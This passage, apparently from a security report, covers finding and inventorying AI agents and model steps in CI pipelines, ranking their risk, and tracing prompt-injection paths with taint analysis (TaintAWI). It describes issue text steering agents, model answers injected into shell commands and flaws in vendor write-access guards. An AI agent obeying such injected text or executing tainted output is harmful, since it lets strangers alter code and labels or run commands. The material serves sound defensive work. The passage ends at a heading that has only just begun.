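The searches found 10,851 repositories, of which 10,792 were still available when the researchers collected the files. These repositories had 78,477 workflow files, and 13,392 of the files (17%) called at least one of the candidate actions directly. This percentage isn't the share of all GitHub workflows that use AI, because the corpus includes only repositories that had at least one such workflow.

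Wang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the 1,033 candidates that had usable descriptions, giving it each action's settings file, documentation and source code. The model labelled 160 as agents, 572 as model-only actions and 301 as neither. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 of the resulting records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries in them.

Almost three in ten actions in this "AI-assisted" collection therefore contained no language model. An organisation that used the whole Marketplace category as its name list would add many false matches to its inventory and would have to keep updating the list. The category contained 1,122 action repositories when Ogenrwot and colleagues copied it on 8 September 2026.

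Four of the auditor's five names have published counts in the corpus. Anthropic's action appears in 5,212 workflows, GitHub's `ai-inference` in 795, OpenAI's in 492 and Google's current one in 244. These add up to 6,743, or about half of the 13,392. The number of distinct workflows may be lower, because a workflow that calls two of the actions is counted twice.

The total of 13,392 is also too high as a count of workflows that use a model, because the searches included the 301 actions that don't use one. The researchers reviewed 22 actions with more than 100 references by hand, but their table of widely used agents and model-only actions has only ten rows, so the other 12 probably use no model. At 100 references each, those 12 could account for 1,200 workflows or more. Excluding 1,200 would raise the four names' share to about 55%, and excluding more would raise it further.

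Extending the list to all ten actions in that table brings the total to 7,858, or 59% of the corpus. (The paper's text has 7,258, but the ten counts add up to 7,858.) The six extra names add only eight percentage points, and the remaining workflows are spread across roughly a thousand actions. A company would do better to collect and classify all the action names, perhaps a few hundred, that occur in its own workflow files.

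The short list does better when only agents are counted. The table has seven agent actions with 6,795 references in total, and the three that the auditor names account for 5,948 of those, or 88%. The other 153 agent actions have fewer than 100 references each, and their total is unknown.

All these percentages cover only workflows that call an action by name, because Wang and colleagues found them that way. A list of action names can find a shrinking share of agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues report that the share of newly detected agent workflows using a known agent's action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, compiled agentic workflows rose from 0.4% to 26.6%, and most of the rest were commands in script steps.

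The best method also depends on which agent a company uses. At the latest count, 77% of Claude workflows used a published action, but 51% of Codex workflows ran a command and 48% of Copilot workflows were compiled agentic workflows. A company that mainly uses Claude could find most of its agents by searching for action names, but one that uses Codex would miss at least half. Scanning for the commands and the compiled file header as well takes little extra work and finds most of the agents that action names miss.

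### Why public counts disagree

Isbarov and colleagues also counted workflow files that refer to the three vendors' actions, using GitHub's code search in September 2026. Their totals are several times those of the earlier corpus:

| Action | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Isbarov and colleagues, September 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,212 | about 30,300 | 5.8 |
| Codex | 492 | about 2,200 | 4.5 |
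| Gemini CLI | 244 | about 1,600 | 6.6 |

Use of Claude's action probably rose from May to September, but the two teams also counted differently. If growth explained the whole difference in the first row, use would have doubled about every seven weeks. Wang and colleagues left out forks, removed duplicates and required a `uses:` line with the action's name followed by `@`. Their searches may also have missed files because each query covers a limited number of repositories. Isbarov and colleagues give rounded totals from a code search. GitHub's website search includes forks, so if they used it without excluding them, one workflow file in a popular project could be counted hundreds of times.

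Differences in method can produce a gap of this size without any growth. Khelifi and colleagues found compiled agentic workflows in 1,528 repositories around August 2026. In early October, Ogenrwot and colleagues found them in 377, about a quarter as many, so growth can't explain the difference. Khelifi's team accepted any repository the search returned, while Ogenrwot's required at least 300 commits (saved changes) and some activity in the past year. Most of the repositories in the larger count were presumably too small or too new to qualify.

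For Claude's action, the ratio of 5.8 is the product of real growth and the difference in method. If the number of workflows doubled between the two counts, the September method finds 2.9 times as many as the earlier one would have found on the same day. If the number tripled, the factor is 1.9. The two totals alone aren't enough to tell which is closer. The dataset that Ogenrwot and colleagues released includes the dated history of each workflow file, so someone could measure the growth separately by counting the files that used the action on 1 May and on 1 September in the same repositories. The result would apply only to larger, active projects.

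A company that repeats its own scan faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the spring scan finds 40 agents and the autumn scan finds 70, some of the extra 30 may have already been there in spring, in repositories the first scan couldn't open or under names not yet on its list. The company can check this if it keeps the script, the name lists and the list of repositories with each inventory. It can then run the autumn version of the script on the spring versions of the files, which are still in the repositories' histories, to see how many of the 30 are new.

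## Finding the agents that workflow files do not show

A scan of workflow files can't find an agent that runs on a vendor's machines or that someone set up on a web page. It can also miss one inside a container image, a packaged set of programs that a pipeline can start as a unit. These agents leave traces in other records, such as lists of installed apps, audit logs, bills and network logs. Each record covers only some kinds of agent, and several identify a repository or a person but not the agent.

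### Apps that a vendor hosts

The list of installed apps is the first record to check for agents that run on a vendor's machines. GitHub (2019) introduced a way for organisation owners to request a list of every GitHub App installed on the organisation's repositories. According to GitHub, each entry contains the app's short name, its permissions, the events it receives, its installation date, and whether it covers all repositories or only selected ones. No field marks an app as an AI agent, so someone has to look up each unfamiliar name. An entry also doesn't show whether the agent has ever run.

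An organisation can let its developers assign work on GitHub to Claude or Codex as "partner agents", and turning either one on installs an app. GitHub states that the list of installed apps leaves these apps out, although the audit log shows what they do. An organisation that checked only the list could therefore miss that Claude was opening pull requests. Partner agents are turned on in the organisation's Copilot settings. The audit log records a change to those settings as `copilot.cfb_org_settings_changed`, but the fields that GitHub lists for this event don't include which setting changed.

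Other companies can offer their own agents through GitHub as agent apps. GitHub explains that these run on Copilot cloud agent and that whoever installs one chooses whether to enable its agent features, so an installed app may have no active agent. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) describes daily and 28-day reports that count the jobs each agent started. The reports combine apps that belong to the same agent into one entry, and omit agents that GitHub can't identify. They are good evidence that the agents they list are in use, but only weak evidence that other agents aren't.

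### GitHub's agent control plane

GitHub's agent control plane is a set of pages where a company's administrators manage agents and see what they have done. It is part of the enterprise account, which groups a company's organisations. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* lists the agents that the control plane covers: Copilot cloud agent, Copilot code review, partner agents such as Claude and Codex, and custom agents, which are versions of Copilot cloud agent with their own prompts and tools. Agents that run in the code editor Visual Studio Code are managed elsewhere.

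The control plane lists sessions. A session is one whole interaction with an agent on a task, such as fixing an issue assigned to it. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* describes new filters for status, repository and user, in addition to the existing ones for agent and organisation.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about how far back the session list goes. *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* says administrators can view all sessions from the last 24 hours. GitHub's guidance on governing agents gives 28 days, and its list of session filters uses seven days as the example for the timeframe filter. An administrator can check by setting the filter to 28 days and looking at the oldest session returned. Until then, it is safer to assume 24 hours and save the list every day.

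The audit log goes back 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains the fields that matter most:

- `actor_is_agent` is true if an AI agent performed the action.
- `user` is the person who initiated it.
- `agent_session_id` links the event to a session, if it came from one.

The same page suggests searching for `actor:Copilot`, but that search may leave out Claude and Codex. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*, the audit log on the Agents page is already filtered to include Copilot and third-party agents, so it is a better starting point. The log contains events such as a new pull request, but not the agent's prompt or reasoning.

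Only its creator can see a Copilot automation, but anyone who can read the repository can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt. If the same prompt recurs in one repository under one user, it probably comes from an automation. The pull requests are less helpful because GitHub attributes them to the automation's creator. GitHub (2026) provides daily counts of the pull requests that Copilot's coding agent opens in each repository, but an automation that only labels issues wouldn't affect those counts.

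A search of agent sessions will miss any automation that has never run. GitHub lets a creator choose the comment text that starts an automation, so months could pass before anyone posts that text. GitHub's *Creating automations with Copilot cloud agent* mentions a page where each user can see all their own automations across repositories. Asking people to send in what that page shows is slow, but it can reveal these automations. Organisations only need to ask people with write access to a private or internal repository, since automations aren't available in public ones.

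### Agents that an ordinary workflow step starts

GitHub's documentation does not indicate that the control plane covers agents started by an ordinary workflow step. Its definition of a session covers tasks given to Copilot cloud agent or a custom agent, and the third-party agents it describes are those that developers enable through GitHub. Anthropic's action in the labelling example fits neither description, and its changes appear under the shared `github-actions[bot]` account. GitHub's list of audit log events includes separate fields for bots and agents, but nothing in the documentation suggests that GitHub marks such a run as an agent.

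An empty session list is therefore no evidence that a repository has no pipeline agents. A company can test this by having a harmless agent open a pull request from a workflow in a test repository, then searching the session list and audit log for the agent.

Copilot's command-line tool is a less clear case. GitHub offers a stream of session data, including prompts and tool calls, from all Copilot clients, including the command-line tool. The stream is available only to companies that use managed accounts, which they create and control for their staff. Each record has a field for the user who made the request, but GitHub says that no individual user is associated with the request when the tool signs in with the workflow token. GitHub doesn't document what the field contains in that case, or whether the stream includes such runs.

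The bill is a more reliable sign. GitHub charges these runs directly to the organisation that owns the repository, and the charges appear in the organisation's billing dashboard (GitHub, 2026). They show that the tool is running somewhere, but someone may still have to find the repository. A static scan for the permission `copilot-requests: write` can help, because a workflow needs it to use the tool this way.

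The session list sometimes shows agents that the scan misses. mathewsachin (2026) describes a workflow that assigns an issue to Copilot, which then starts work as a cloud agent. The workflow needs a separate stored token to do this, because GitHub stops changes made with the workflow token from triggering further automation. A scan for agent actions and commands might find nothing in the file, but the cloud agent's session should appear in the control plane.

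### Agents inside images and scripts

A workflow file may contain only a line that starts a container image or calls a script. If the script is in the repository, the scan can open it. An image needs a separate tool that lists its installed packages. The list shows whether an agent is installed but not whether anything runs it, and it misses an agent that a script downloads during the job.

The names of stored keys provide another clue. GitHub shows administrators the names of secrets but not their values, and a key called `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in a repository with no known agent is worth investigating. Many keys have less helpful names, such as `PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`, which GitHub uses in an example for Copilot's command-line tool. A run that uses the workflow token needs no stored key at all. Administrators also have more than one place to look, since GitHub now has a separate "Agents" type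 of secret alongside the type for Actions, according to Collab365's *GitHub adds organization secrets for Copilot cloud agents*.

Network logs can reveal an agent wherever it is installed, as long as its calls to the model cross a network the company monitors. kenhuangus recommends looking for regular connections to addresses such as `api.anthropic.com`, `api.openai.com` and `generativelanguage.googleapis.com`. Because the contents are encrypted, the log alone doesn't show whether a connection came from an agent, a model step or a test of a product that calls a model. If the company sends all model requests through its own gateway, the network log won't show the runner connecting to the vendor, so the gateway's log is the one to check. Neither log normally includes agents that run on GitHub's own machines.

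### GitLab, Azure DevOps and Jenkins

Other pipeline services also use configuration files, but a scan that reads only files in repositories will miss some of their pipelines.

GitLab normally reads the pipeline configuration from `.gitlab-ci.yml`. A project's settings can point to a different file, even in another project, and the file can include others. GitLab can return the configuration with all included files merged in, and scanning that version is easier than following each reference. It still doesn't contain the text of separate scripts or the contents of container images.

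Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service, has older "classic" pipelines that people build in a web editor, with no file in the repository. Jenkins, an open-source program that companies usually run themselves, has "freestyle" jobs whose settings are stored on the Jenkins server. To find agents in either, an organisation needs to get the list of pipelines from the service itself, then export and search each definition. A list from one Jenkins server will miss jobs on any others, and a large company may have servers that only one team knows about. Network logs can help find those servers, because the jobs usually run on the company's own machines.

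Both services also use the word "agent" for a machine that runs jobs, which this report calls a runner. A text search for "agent" will therefore match almost every Jenkins pipeline file.

### Watching the runner

Runtime monitoring finds agents while a pipeline runs. A monitor on the runner records which processes start and which addresses they contact. If a job starts a process called `claude`, the monitor can record it even if the command was inside a script that the scan did not cover. A team can add the monitor as the first step of a job, or the company can install it on the runners it operates.

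Kurmi (2025) argues in *When AI Meets CI/CD* that ordinary endpoint security software is poorly suited to monitoring pipelines, because it records low-level activity without linking it to a workflow, job or step. He wrote the article for StepSecurity, which sells Harden-Runner, a monitor that makes those links. His main example is an attack in which malicious code came from an address owned by GitHub, so the address itself would not have looked suspicious. This matters less for building an inventory, which only requires recognising an agent's program or a model vendor's address. Linking activity to a workflow step is still useful because it shows which file to open. The article doesn't measure how many agents the product finds.

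Containers can hide an agent from a monitor outside them. In a demonstration that kenhuangus describes, security software on a developer's laptop could detect the container program Docker but not the copy of Claude Code inside the container. This is usually less of a problem on a Linux runner. Docker on a laptop often runs inside a virtual machine, but containers on Linux share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a monitor on the host can generally detect their processes. A company can test its monitor by running a known agent in a container.

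Coverage is a bigger limitation. If teams have to add the monitor to their own workflow files, it will probably be missing from the files that nobody has reviewed. Installing it on the company's runners covers every job on those machines, but not jobs on GitHub's machines.

### Agents that seldom run

Session lists, network logs and runtime monitors only show agents that run during the recording period, so an agent that prepares release notes once a quarter is easy to miss. If an agent runs at random times, on average λ times a day, the chance that it runs at least once in T days is 1 − e^(−λT). The table gives this chance for four periods. GitHub's session list covers the first period if the 24-hour reading is correct, its longer usage reports cover 28 days, and its audit log covers 180 days.

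| Average frequency | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 13% | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
| Once every 30 days | 3% | 21% | 61% | over 99% |
| Once every 90 days | 1% | 7% | 27% | 86% |

Agents on a fixed schedule are easier to find, since one that runs every Monday will always appear in a seven-day record. Agents that respond to events can be harder to find than the table suggests, because events often come in bursts. An agent that runs ten times on the day of a release and then not again for months is less likely to appear in the record than one whose ten runs are spread over the same period. A static scan doesn't have this problem, because the workflow file is there whether or not the workflow has run.

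### Merging the records into one list

A scan returns steps in files, a network log returns connections, and a session list returns runs, so adding up the entries would count some agents many times. The company first has to decide what counts as one agent. For workflow files, it can be one step, counted separately for each workflow that calls it. For a hosted app, it can be one app in one organisation, with a note of the repositories it covers. For an automation, it can be one prompt in one repository under one creator.

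Here is how Acme might merge five of its records:

| Source | Record | Entry in the merged list |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Agent in `acme/shop`, file `pr.yml`, job `checks` | Agent 1 |
| Network log | Runner 14 contacted `api.anthropic.com` at 09:12 | Agent 1, seen running |
| Stored keys | `SUMMARY_KEY` in `acme/shop` | Agent 1, its credential |
| Session list | 30 sessions with the same prompt, repository and user | Agent 2, probably an automation |
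| Installed apps | Claude app on all repositories | Not counted until someone checks its use |

GitHub records which runner handled each job and when, so the network record can be matched to the first agent. If runner 14 handled only the `checks` job from 09:10 to 09:15, a connection it made in that time came from that job. If many runners share one outgoing address, the log may not be enough to identify the job, and the connection should stay on a separate list of leads.

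Matching should use stable identifiers where they exist. GitHub warns that an agent's display name can change between usage reports and recommends grouping by `agent_id`. Each merged entry should keep its original records so someone can undo a wrong match.

### Estimating how many agents are still missing

Suppose that Acme's static scan finds 120 agents and its network logs show 90. After matching, 60 agents are on both lists. The combined list has 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 agents:

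| | In the network logs | Not in the network logs |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the scan | 60 | 60 |
| Missed by the scan | 30 | unknown |

Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method described earlier, estimates the total number of agents. The logs contain 60 of the 120 agents that the scan found, or half. If the logs also contain half of all agents, the 90 agents in them are half of a total of 180. The two lists together contain 150 agents, so about 30 would be missing from both. Chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about 18 agents.

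The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so that an agent the scan missed is as likely to be in the logs as one it found. If the same agents are hard for both searches to find, the estimate is too low. Both could easily miss an agent inside an image that runs once a quarter, for example. If the logs contain only a third of the agents that the scan missed, then the 30 agents found only in the logs are a third of 90. That leaves 60 that neither search found and makes the total 210.

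The estimate is too high if each search is good at finding what the other misses. If the logs contain three quarters of the agents that the scan missed, and that three quarters is 30 agents, then the scan missed 40. Neither search found the other ten, so the total is 160. This could happen if most of the agents that the scan can't find are in Jenkins jobs on company machines, where network logs work well.

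Agents on GitHub's machines need to be considered separately because the logs don't cover them. Suppose that 40 of the 60 agents found only by the scan run there. On company machines, the scan then found 80 agents and the logs 90, with 60 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 120. To reach a total of 180, Acme has to assume, without confirmation from the logs, that GitHub's machines run 60 agents and that the scan found two thirds of them, as it did on company machines.

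The estimate of 180 excludes hosted apps and Copilot automations because neither search can find them, so it is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of all Acme's agents. Acme has to count these apps and automations from app lists and session records and add them to the total.

Mistakes in merging the lists also affect the estimate. If Acme fails to recognise ten of the 60 matches, the combined list grows to 160 and the estimate rises to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216, although no new agents exist. Comparing today's files with a year of network logs causes a similar error, because agents that teams have since removed appear only in the logs.

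Acme could test the estimate by hand by choosing repositories and Jenkins jobs at random, asking the teams responsible what runs in each, and reading the scripts and images. If the true total is 180 and this check finds 30 agents of the kinds that the two searches cover, about 25 of them should already be on the list of 150. If only 15 are, the list contains about half of Acme's agents, and the total is closer to 300.

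## Recording what each agent can do and who can reach it

Acme knows from the merged list where its agents run, but not which of them could do serious damage. That depends on what an agent can read or change, and on who can influence it. An agent that can rewrite code is a modest risk if only three senior developers can start it and it reads only what they write, but a serious risk if it reads every bug report strangers post.

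### Ten fields for each agent

A record with ten fields is enough to start with. Here it is for the agent in `acme/shop` that summarises pull requests:

| Field | Value | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dana Ruiz, web team | The team |
| Purpose | Give reviewers a short summary | The owner, starting from the prompt |
| Trigger | `pull_request` | `on` block of the calling workflow |
| Readable input | The proposed changes and the repository's files | Prompt, variables, tools and earlier steps |
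| Tools | View changes, post a comment | `claude_args` and the action's defaults |
| Token permissions | Read code, write to pull requests | `permissions` block or GitHub's settings |
| Secrets | `SUMMARY_KEY` | Every step of the job |
| Guards | Write access required (default) | `if` conditions and the action's documentation |
| Version | Action `v1`, model not fixed | `uses` line and the log of a recent run |
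| Last review | None | The company's own records |

Workflow files don't reliably include an agent's owner, purpose or last review date. A file's history shows who added it, but that person may have left or only copied a template. The owner should be someone who can say whether the team still needs the agent. A prompt describes the agent's task, but not whether anyone uses the result. The review date stays blank until someone has reviewed the agent, because the date of a scan only shows when the scan found the agent.

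The trigger is easy to copy into the record. For an agent in a shared workflow, the calling workflow's trigger is what matters. Trail of Bits flags `issues`, `issue_comment` and `pull_request_target`, all of which outsiders can set off.

The readable input field takes the most work to fill in, because text can reach a model in several ways. A workflow can paste an issue's text into the prompt. It can also put the text in an environment variable and mention only the variable's name in the prompt. Trail of Bits calls this the most commonly missed route, since reviewers look for event data in the prompt and find none. The prompt can also contain only an issue number, as in the labelling example, and the agent then fetches the text with a command. Test logs and files such as `CLAUDE.md` also belong in this field if the agent reads them.

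Experts disagree about how safe it is for an agent to fetch an issue's text. Wang and colleagues recommend fetching as safer than pasting the text into the prompt, because it keeps a stranger's words out of what the maintainers wrote. Trail of Bits lists fetching among the routes an attacker could use, because the agent still reads those words. Fetching may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the text, but a stranger still wrote them, so the record should list the issue's text in both cases.

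The tool list for Anthropic's action is in `claude_args` or a separate settings file. OpenAI's action has a `sandbox` setting, which limits the files and network addresses that Codex can reach. If a setting is missing, the action uses its default, which only the documentation shows. Different versions of a tool may also enforce the same explicit list differently. For example, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, covers a weakness in Google's Gemini CLI. The fix, available from version 0.39.1, includes changes to tool allowlisting.

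A model step has no tools, so its record should instead describe what later steps do with the answer.

Token permissions can be missing from the file as well. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* explains that the token starts with the default permissions of the enterprise, organisation or repository, which the `permissions` block then adjusts. Without that block, identical copies of a file in different organisations can give the token different permissions. Someone with access to the settings has to look up the default. They should also check whether an administrator has allowed write tokens for workflows started by pull requests from forks, since GitHub normally withholds write access from these.

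Everything in a run shares one trust domain by default, so the record should include every secret the job uses, including those for other steps, such as a cloud password for a later deployment. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a default setting that reduces this exposure by removing administrator rights on the runner before Codex starts, which protects secrets held in memory. The `read-only` strategy, despite its name, leaves Codex running with those rights, and OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to protect secrets.

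Some guards are visible in the workflow file, such as an `if` condition that skips the job unless a maintainer has applied a certain label. Others are built into the action, like the write-access check in Anthropic's action. OpenAI's *codex action* page on GitHub lists a similar default for Codex, which people with write access can start. The `allow-users` setting adds other named people, and bots have to pass the same check unless someone turns on `allow-bots`. The record should state a default guard explicitly, because a blank field could mean either that the default applies or that nobody looked.

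The record needs separate fields for the guard, which checks who started the agent, and the input the agent can read, because a trusted person can start an agent that reads a stranger's text. For example, if a maintainer asks Claude to fix an outsider's issue, the run passes the guard and Claude reads what the outsider wrote. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case where Anthropic's action tied its permission check and its filter for late comments to different events.

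The action's version matters partly because built-in guards can have bugs. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports a flaw in the write-access check of Anthropic's action. Anthropic fixed it within four days of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, but a team that had pinned the action to an older version would have kept the flaw. The `uses` line gives only the action's version. If a workflow leaves `codex-version` and `model` blank, OpenAI's action installs the newest Codex program and uses its default model, so the log of a recent run is a better place to find which Codex version and model were used.

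### Two ways to rank agents

Acme has 150 records and needs to decide which to review first. Trail of Bits rates each problem it finds as High, Medium, Low or Info based on six factors: the trigger, the tools and sandbox, the list of people who can start the agent, how directly outside text reaches the model, the permissions and secrets, and whether the run has full access to secrets. It gives no formula for combining these factors.

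Sarig and Cohen (2026), in *Introducing*, announce a product from the security company Pillar that sorts risks by type. They consider two types the most serious. "Excessive agency" means the agent can run arbitrary code, use the runner's shell or push commits. "Triggered by untrusted input" means something users control, such as a comment or pull request description, starts the agent. The product also reports exposed secrets and supply-chain risks.

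Suppose that Acme has two workflows that ask Claude to fix a reported bug. Both use Anthropic's action with the same prompt, an unrestricted shell, write access to the code and a stored model key. A maintainer starts `fix-on-request.yml` by hand and types in an issue number. `fix-new-issues.yml` runs on every new issue, and its author has opened the guard to everyone. Applying the six factors gives:

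| Factor | `fix-on-request.yml` | `fix-new-issues.yml` |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Manual: lower | New issue: higher |
| Tools and sandbox | Full shell: higher | Full shell: higher |
| Who can start it | People with write access: lower | Anyone: higher |
| Path of outside text | Agent fetches it: lower | Agent fetches it: lower |
| Permissions and secrets | Can change code: higher | Can change code: higher |
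| Access to secrets in the run | Full: higher | Full: higher |

`fix-new-issues.yml` would almost certainly be rated High. For `fix-on-request.yml`, three factors raise the rating and three lower it, so one reviewer might choose Medium and another Low. Ranking the two workflows by Pillar's types gives the same order, because both have excessive agency but only `fix-new-issues.yml` starts on untrusted input.

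The order is less clear if Acme removes that workflow's shell and write access to code, so that it can only add labels. Each workflow then has one of Pillar's two findings, and the types alone don't show which is worse. Trail of Bits' factors don't settle it either, since about half of them now raise each workflow's rating. It is probably better to review `fix-on-request.yml` first, because a maintainer could unknowingly run it on a malicious issue and the agent could then change the code, whereas a wrong label is easy to undo. Acme could order its whole list the same way, starting with agents that have both findings and then ranking the rest by the worst thing each could do.

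Sources differ widely on how to rate an open guard by itself. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, which documents a check in a workflow scanner, rates `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` as critical whenever a known agent action has it. Trail of Bits rates the same setting Low or Info unless it also finds a way for outside text to reach the model. If an agent runs on every new issue but reads only the project's own list of recent changes, a stranger can make it run and cost the company money, but can't give it instructions. The sisaku-security rule gives this agent the same rating as `fix-new-issues.yml`. The rule is quicker to apply because it needs only one line of the file, while Trail of Bits' rating requires someone to work out where the text goes.

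### Tracing untrusted text with taint analysis

Taint analysis traces where untrusted data can go in a program without running it. It marks the places where outsiders' data enters (sources) and the operations where that data could cause harm (sinks), then looks for paths between them. Any value that an outsider may have influenced is "tainted". Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a tool that applies this method to GitHub workflows.

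Its sources include the titles and text of issues, pull requests and comments, as well as branch names and commit messages. Its sinks are agents' prompts and commands in later steps that can change something, such as `gh issue edit` or `git push`. A path counts as blocked if a guard in the action or workflow keeps outsiders from using it. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore malicious instructions doesn't count as a guard, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

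TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph that connects values and steps wherever data can pass from one to another. It then applies five rules:

1. Every source is tainted.
2. If data can flow from a tainted value to another value, the other value is tainted.
3. If a tainted value reaches an agent's prompt, the tool reports a prompt-to-agent case.
4. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of an agent or a model step, everything that the agent or model step returns is tainted.
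5. If a tainted answer can flow to a sink in a later step, the tool reports a prompt-to-script case.

Wang and colleagues write τ(v) = ⊤ when a value v is tainted. For one call A to an AI action, the fourth rule is:

τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤

In an ordinary program, taint spreads only if data passes from u to v. Here the issue can change the model's answer even if the model copies none of its words. To be safe, the rule taints the answer whether or not the outsider's text affected it.

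The third rule covers only agents because a model step can't act on its prompt, so model steps can lead only to prompt-to-script cases.

Both patterns occur in the issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, mentioned earlier. The data flows like this:

```
issue title and text
  -> prompt of the Codex action          prompt-to-agent case
  -> final message from Codex            tainted under rule 4
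  -> output of the first job
  -> variable in the second job
  -> command that applies the labels     prompt-to-script case
```

OpenAI's action normally runs only for users with write access, but the workflow let anyone trigger it so that outsiders' issues would also be labelled. An outsider could therefore try to influence the agent or the labels that the script applied.

If a script uses a model's answer carelessly, the consequences can go beyond labels. A script in one of Google's example workflows checked that the model had chosen valid labels but not that it had returned the right issue number, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. An older GitHub template inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, where part of the answer could run as code.

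### From 881 risky workflows to 496 confirmed cases

TaintAWI found a path from untrusted text to a sink in 881 of the 13,392 workflows in the corpus (6.6%). Guards blocked the path in 362 of them, and the tool reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, judging 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms.

Most of the 362 guarded workflows (306) relied only on a guard built into the action. Another 27 relied only on a condition in the workflow, and 29 had both. In total, 56 of the 881 workflows (6.4%) had an effective check added in the workflow itself.

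However, Wang and colleagues found such a guard in only 21 of the 1,033 actions they classified. Even excluding the 301 actions that don't use a model, the share is under 3%. Of the ten most widely used AI actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's main ones have a caller check.

In 429 of the 496 confirmed cases, the untrusted text was an issue's title or body, which anyone with an account can write on most public projects. The researchers concluded that 391 cases could lead to changes on GitHub, such as edits, comments or labels, and that 307, including some of the same cases, could lead to shell commands or other tool use.

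"Confirmed" here means that the researchers judged a case exploitable when they reviewed it, which doesn't show that every workflow worked. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, 156 were in repositories with no stars and no record of a successful run, so some may never have run properly. TaintAWI can also miss cases that involve unfamiliar actions or complicated scripts. The researchers checked 400 reports that came only from other tools and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

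TaintAWI also doesn't treat an issue number as a source. If a workflow passes the agent only a number and the agent fetches the text itself, as in Acme's `fix-new-issues.yml`, TaintAWI seems likely to find no path from an outsider to the prompt. An agent that such a tool doesn't report may therefore still read text from outsiders while it has full shell access.

### Most of the confirmed cases were model steps

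Cases were distributed very unevenly across actions. The table divides the confirmed cases for five of them by the number of workflows in the corpus that use each one:

| Action | Type | Caller check | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/ai-inference` | Model step | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | Agent | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | Agent | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
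| `codex-action` | Agent | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-action` | Agent | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |

GitHub's `ai-inference` accounts for 393 of the confirmed cases (79%), although it only returns text. An inventory that listed agents but left out model steps would have missed at least those cases. A search that stopped at the prompt would also have missed them. TaintAWI found 103 prompt-to-agent cases, the same as the number of confirmed cases that involved other actions. The rest were prompt-to-script cases, in which a script that ran after the model step caused the harm.

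Pipeline steps that call a model are also easy to overlook. GitHub (2025) offered ready-made steps that labelled issues and screened comments for spam. They called the model using the workflow token, so a search for stored model keys would have missed them.

The 49% may be too high for `ai-inference` as a whole. devops-actions' *AI Inference* (2026), a catalogue page for the action, listed 2,061 repositories that used it in February 2026, compared with the 795 workflows in the corpus. Even on the extreme assumption that none of the missing workflows had a risky path, the share would be roughly a fifth, still well above the share for any of the four agents in the table.

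### How much default guards explain

The share for GitHub's `ai-inference` is about 200 times the share for Anthropic's main action. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic's action doesn't run for people without write access, while GitHub's does. Anthropic's other action, `claude-code-base-action`, supports this, because it runs the same agent without checking who triggered it and its share is 35 times that of the main action. Some of that difference may come from who chooses the base action, since they may want to build their own workflow around it.

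The number of blocked paths limits how much the guards can explain. If all 306 workflows protected only by an action's own guard used Anthropic's main action, and each would have become a confirmed case without the guard, then removing it would raise Anthropic's total from 13 to 319, or 6.1% of its workflows. Anthropic's guard can therefore account for a factor of at most about 25, and probably less, because some of the 306 must have used other actions, such as OpenAI's. That leaves a factor of at least eight unexplained.

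A missing caller check doesn't lead to a high share of confirmed cases on its own, either. The corpus contains 300 workflows that use `testdriverai/action`, an agent without a caller check, and at most 13 of them (about 4%) can be among the confirmed cases.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what people use each action for. GitHub introduced `ai-inference` with a tutorial that starts by granting write access to issues, and its first example is for requesting more information from people who report bugs. A workflow built this way sends outsiders' text to a model and acts on the answer, which is the pattern TaintAWI looks for. Copying made the pattern more common, and 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports came from old copies of one GitHub template.

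The counting method may also make agents look safer than they are. A model step can't fetch an issue, so the workflow has to put the text in the prompt, where TaintAWI can trace it. Claude can fetch the issue itself, or start from an `@claude` comment in a workflow that has no `prompt` line. Many of the 5,212 workflows may therefore let Claude read outsiders' text in ways that TaintAWI would not detect. The 0.25% figure is good evidence that few workflows using Anthropic's action both paste outsiders' text into the prompt and let outsiders start the agent, but it is a poor guide to how often Claude reads such text after a maintainer has started it.

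### What changed when GitHub Models closed

The 393 cases are as of May 2026, when `ai-inference` could still use GitHub Models. GitHub (2026) scheduled short test outages for 16 and 23 July to help users prepare for the closure of GitHub Models. A case whose model step has stopped working can't be exploited, but some owners will have connected the step to another service, so the number still exploitable is unknown.

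Willison (2026), a developer, found out about the closure on 9 August, when one of his workflows, which used a model to write short summaries of the folders in a repository, failed. He fixed it by giving it an OpenAI key with a monthly spending limit. In an inventory, that repair would change the model and add a stored secret, but the trigger and purpose would stay the same. Other owners may follow GitHub's suggestion to use Copilot for AI workflows. If they replace a model step with Copilot's command-line tool, the step becomes an agent, and its record also needs a list of tools.

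## What has gone wrong with agents exposed to outsiders

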